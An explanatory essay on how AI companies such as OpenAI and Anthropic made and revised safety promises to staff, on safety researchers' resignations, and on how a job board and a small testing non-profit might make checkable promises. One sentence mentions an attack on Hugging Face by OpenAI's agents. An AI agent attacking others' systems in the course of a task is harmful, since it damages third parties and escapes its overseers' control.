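A researcher might accept $150,000 a year from a safety non-profit when an AI company has offered her $400,000. After three years she would have given up $750,000. If the non-profit then starts selling tools that make models more capable, she keeps her job and her pay but loses what she gave up the money for, which her written contract probably doesn't mention.

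Thompson and Bunderson proposed a theory and did not measure how strongly people react. *The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes* (Zhao, Wayne and colleagues, 2007) combined 51 studies and provides the best general figures. Employees' belief that their employer had broken its promises had a correlation of 0.65 with mistrust of the employer and 0.42 with the intention to quit. If these measures follow bell curves, about 73% of people who see more broken promises than average also trust their employer less than average. The correlation with actually leaving was only 0.06, which chance could explain. An employer that watches only its resignation rate could therefore miss most of the damage.

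Those studies mostly asked people about promises and trust in the same questionnaire, so respondents' general bad mood may explain part of the link. They also dealt mainly with promises about pay, training and promotion. Nobody appears to have measured what happens when an AI company changes its mission, but the histories of OpenAI and Anthropic show what staff have objected to and how the companies replied.

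### OpenAI's promises

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work. A few weeks later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

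OpenAI published this email in March 2024, while Musk was suing it for abandoning its founding purpose. It said that "open" had always meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that Musk had agreed at the time that OpenAI need not share the science. That may answer Musk's complaint, since he had read the email, but researchers who joined in 2016 for the freedom to publish had not seen it. Some of them had worked there for two years by April 2018, when OpenAI said in its public Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

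In the Charter, OpenAI also promised that if another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI said it feared a late race that left no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details settled case by case. OpenAI did not specify who would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious, and a company that wants to keep competing can usually find some fault in its rivals.

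In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on "superalignment", meaning the control of AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years, a commitment that sounded relatively easy to check. In the same announcement, it invited machine learning researchers to apply for jobs on the team.

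The promise was ambiguous even though it included a number. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles the amount every year. Over four years it can use 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. Using a fifth of the first year's amount in each of the four years would take 80 units, or about 5% of the total. A recruit who remembered only "20%" would have expected 300 units.

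Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, less than one year into the planned four. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike said he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share of computing power. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Leike's words with later resignations.

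OpenAI broke up the team and told Bloomberg that it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Altman conceded Leike's point that the company had a lot more to do. In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI said that it was keeping the 20% commitment and had always meant it for safety work across the company. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, in which OpenAI committed the 20% to aligning superintelligence. OpenAI has not published figures that would let an outsider check either version.

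The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause should not have existed. The company released former staff from the agreements. Until then, a recruit who heard no criticism from former staff might have wrongly assumed that they had none.

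In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team, formed in 2024. OpenAI described the team's job as helping staff and the public understand the mission. It called the closure a routine reorganisation, moved the six or seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". The closure is much weaker evidence of a broken promise than the superalignment case, because the team was small and its main job was to explain the mission. The researcher Zoë Hitzig also resigned from OpenAI that month, citing "deep reservations" about its plans for advertising, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Her complaint had little to do with takeover, but staff can read many different promises into a mission as broad as benefiting humanity.

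### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

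Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its staff often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon.
- Governments had moved slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than safety.
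- The strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

The company says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, all its close competitors can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation many of its staff fear. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. It argues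 that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

Whether this broke a promise depends on what Anthropic had promised. One employee, giving a personal view, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments, but admitted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Semafor quotes a board member who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no company's safety commitments were worth anything.

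The warning in the old policy is a fair defence against a charge of lying. But suppose a researcher turned down another job in 2024 because an interviewer told her that Anthropic would stop if it could not make its models safe. Her psychological contract included the pledge but not the warning, and Anthropic changed the pledge after she joined.

The company has also kept inconvenient promises. When it released one model in 2025, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one in February 2026. In November 2026 it delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks to improve safety and security, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei said no particular danger prompted the delay and called such delays costly. He also claims that Anthropic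 has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

### Three people who left Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, resigned on 9 February 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced the new policy. He wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The letter does not mention a change of policy, and he did not say exactly why he was leaving. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that he went to write, including poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety.

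Jacob Coxon is a clearer case of someone attracted by a company's reputation. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic was known for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. At both companies he did capabilities work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months.

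Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think nobody else will act as responsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners later. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

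Coxon seems to have expected a safety-minded company to behave differently in a race, and found that Anthropic was racing too. He did not accuse it of breaking a particular promise. When he joined around May, the company had already publicly dropped its promise to pause on its own. Anthropic staff must stay for six months before any shares vest, so he left with none, although he still had shares in OpenAI.

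Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also said it would welcome a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to jointly slow the release of powerful models. In its reply, Anthropic did not dispute that it was racing. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

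Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon resigned, and explained why on 11 September. He agreed that AI companies were creating unprecedented danger, but wrote that "this is not about one particular company". He blamed competition across the industry, and thought Anthropic had avoided, partly by luck, an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He noted that companies which agreed to slow down together could be sued under competition law.

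If Benton is right, the problem remains even when a recruit chooses the employer with the best values and that employer means what it says. He joined METR because he thinks AI companies will restrain themselves only when outsiders can see what they are doing. He wants them to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check whether their safety plans meet a minimum standard.

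### Why others with the same fears stayed

Evan Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager, and Samuel Marks said publicly that they shared Coxon's fears, and both kept their jobs. Hubinger still believed Anthropic was trying its best, and Marks hoped his research would help. Marks added that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down".

Benton describes the same colleagues as trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people may take their places, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. People who agree on the danger can still make different choices, depending on who would replace them and what they could achieve elsewhere. A safety researcher whose replacement would do worse work has a reason to stay. Coxon, whose work made models more capable, mostly lacked that reason.

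Others want to change the companies from within. By the time Coxon left, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed the July letter on slowing development, according to Nolan. Coxon and Amodei both signed it. The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, who also fears a takeover, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he works in AI because the size of the risk depends on choices developers make. That is a reason to want careful developers, and staff can also use it as a standard for judging him.

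Researchers who lose faith in one company often move to another. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Andrea Vallone, another senior safety researcher at OpenAI, later joined his team there, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. A company that gains recruits because a competitor broke its promises is hiring people who have already left one job over safety.

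An employee's decision to stay is weak evidence that a company has kept its word. In September 2026, employees with unvested shares had a great deal to lose by leaving, and some may keep doubts to themselves. Departures in the news are a skewed sample too, since newspapers don't report on people who leave quietly for an ordinary job.

### What a job board owes its readers

Many recruits first see these employers' promises on third-party websites. Soon after the departures from OpenAI in 2024, a critic argued online that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board. The critic cited the superalignment promise and the agreements that had silenced former staff, and said that a company that had misled people about those might also use the word "alignment" for a job that mainly improved its products.

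The person who ran the job board had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first. The board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. It kept those because even a reckless company should protect its models from theft, and a safety team with little power might still do useful research. The person who ran it replied that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer.

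Critics doubted that readers would see the difference. 80,000 Hours exists to help people do good with their careers, so listing a job looks like recommending it. One participant added that anyone able to do important safety work at OpenAI would already have heard of the company, so the listing would mostly influence people who were unsure whether to apply. Another suggested two sections, one for employers that 80,000 Hours endorsed and one for jobs that might be useful anyway. A third preferred a single list with much blunter warnings, such as that a job might be miserable and could do harm. Someone replied that a company might then treat anyone who had taken the board's advice as hostile.

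The critic also asked how likely a job would have to be fake before the board removed it. Let B be the good that a recruit does in a real safety job, H the harm done in one that only carries the label, and q the chance that the job is the second kind. Listing it does more good than harm if

(1 − q)B > qH, which means q < B / (B + H)

The critic put q at about 60% for one advertised alignment job. If the harm would be as large as the good, the limit is 50%, so the board should remove the listing. If a mislabelled job mostly wastes the recruit's time, so that the harm is a quarter of the good, the limit is 80% and the listing can stay. So two people who agree on 60% could still disagree about whether to remove the listing.

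The board's manager declined to give a probability, but said it would count against listing a team if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year or changed its stated goal to include less safety. 80,000 Hours also rewrote its notice about OpenAI to imply less endorsement. These concessions were useful, but the manager still relied heavily on OpenAI's own descriptions of its teams, and a job board adds little if it repeats what a recruit can read on the employer's website.

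A job board can question a dozen former employees more easily than an applicant can. It should tell its readers what it learns, when it last checked, what money or help it receives from the employer, and what would make it remove the listing. It should also criticise accurately, because treating every change of policy as a betrayal makes real betrayals harder to punish. One participant who was otherwise severe on OpenAI objected to calling its new rules on military customers a broken promise, because OpenAI had never promised to refuse such customers.

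### Promises that outsiders can check

An employer can make its mission description more trustworthy by adding promises that staff and outsiders can check. Keeping each promise means giving something up, and an employer that won't do that should leave the promise out.

A commitment with a deadline is the simplest to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal that by 1 January 2027 it would be at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It said it had moderate confidence of success and described the report that would determine whether it had succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October. OpenAI's 20% promise lacked most of these details, because OpenAI never published how it would count the computing power or when it would report.

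An employer that publishes goals with deadlines may fail in public, and may be tempted to set easy goals to avoid this. Deadlines can also make the work worse. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late, and it keeps the admission on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. An employer that changes a deadline should leave the old one visible, as Anthropic does by archiving its former goals.

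A stopping condition tells recruits what would make the organisation halt or change direction. It is the most valuable promise to someone who fears a takeover, and the hardest to keep, because a company that stops may lose its customers, investors and lead. Anthropic withdrew its version for this reason. A condition is worth more if whoever decides that it has been met does not profit from continuing. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether the company followed its procedures. A company that can't promise to stop should say so in interviews, especially if it uses them to ask candidates how they would feel about losing their shares.

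Staff also need notice when the mission changes. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect, so an employee could learn of a change as late as that day. Two months' notice would let people object or look for another job, but it would slow decisions and probably lead to leaks. Staff also need information to judge a change. Until July 2026, everyone at Anthropic with ordinary clearance could read its full risk reports. The company now guarantees the full version to at least 200 of its more than 5,000 staff and gives the others a version with a few passages removed. It says some of the material is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but the restriction leaves most staff relying on colleagues' judgement.

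People should be free to speak after they leave. Anthropic's policy rules out agreements that would stop former staff from raising safety concerns or from revealing that such an agreement exists. Current staff can also report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. This freedom now carries more risk for employers because departing staff can reach more people. Lichtenberg reports that Leike's resignation post had 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days, weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He suggests that anger about data centres had already made the public receptive, and warns that a large audience does not make a claim more credible. Unfair criticism may therefore harm an employer, which can't always respond without revealing private facts about the person who left.

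Larkfield could add four promises to its job description:

| Promise | Cost to Larkfield |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2027 we will publish what happened in each of our four planned tests, including any we abandon. | Several weeks of writing, and a public record of its failures |
| If a developer asks us to soften a finding, we will refuse, stop testing for that developer and say so publicly. | Access to that developer's models, and perhaps to others' |
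| We will give staff 60 days' notice of any change to our mission, and three months' pay to anyone who leaves because of it. | $40,000 for each tester who goes |
| People who leave may criticise us in public, as long as they protect developers' confidential information. | Criticism that it may be unable to answer |

If five testers left over a change of mission, the third promise would cost $200,000. Larkfield has money for only 14 months, and it is most likely to change its mission when that money is running out and a new funder wants something different. The founders should put the $200,000 in a separate account before they print the promise.
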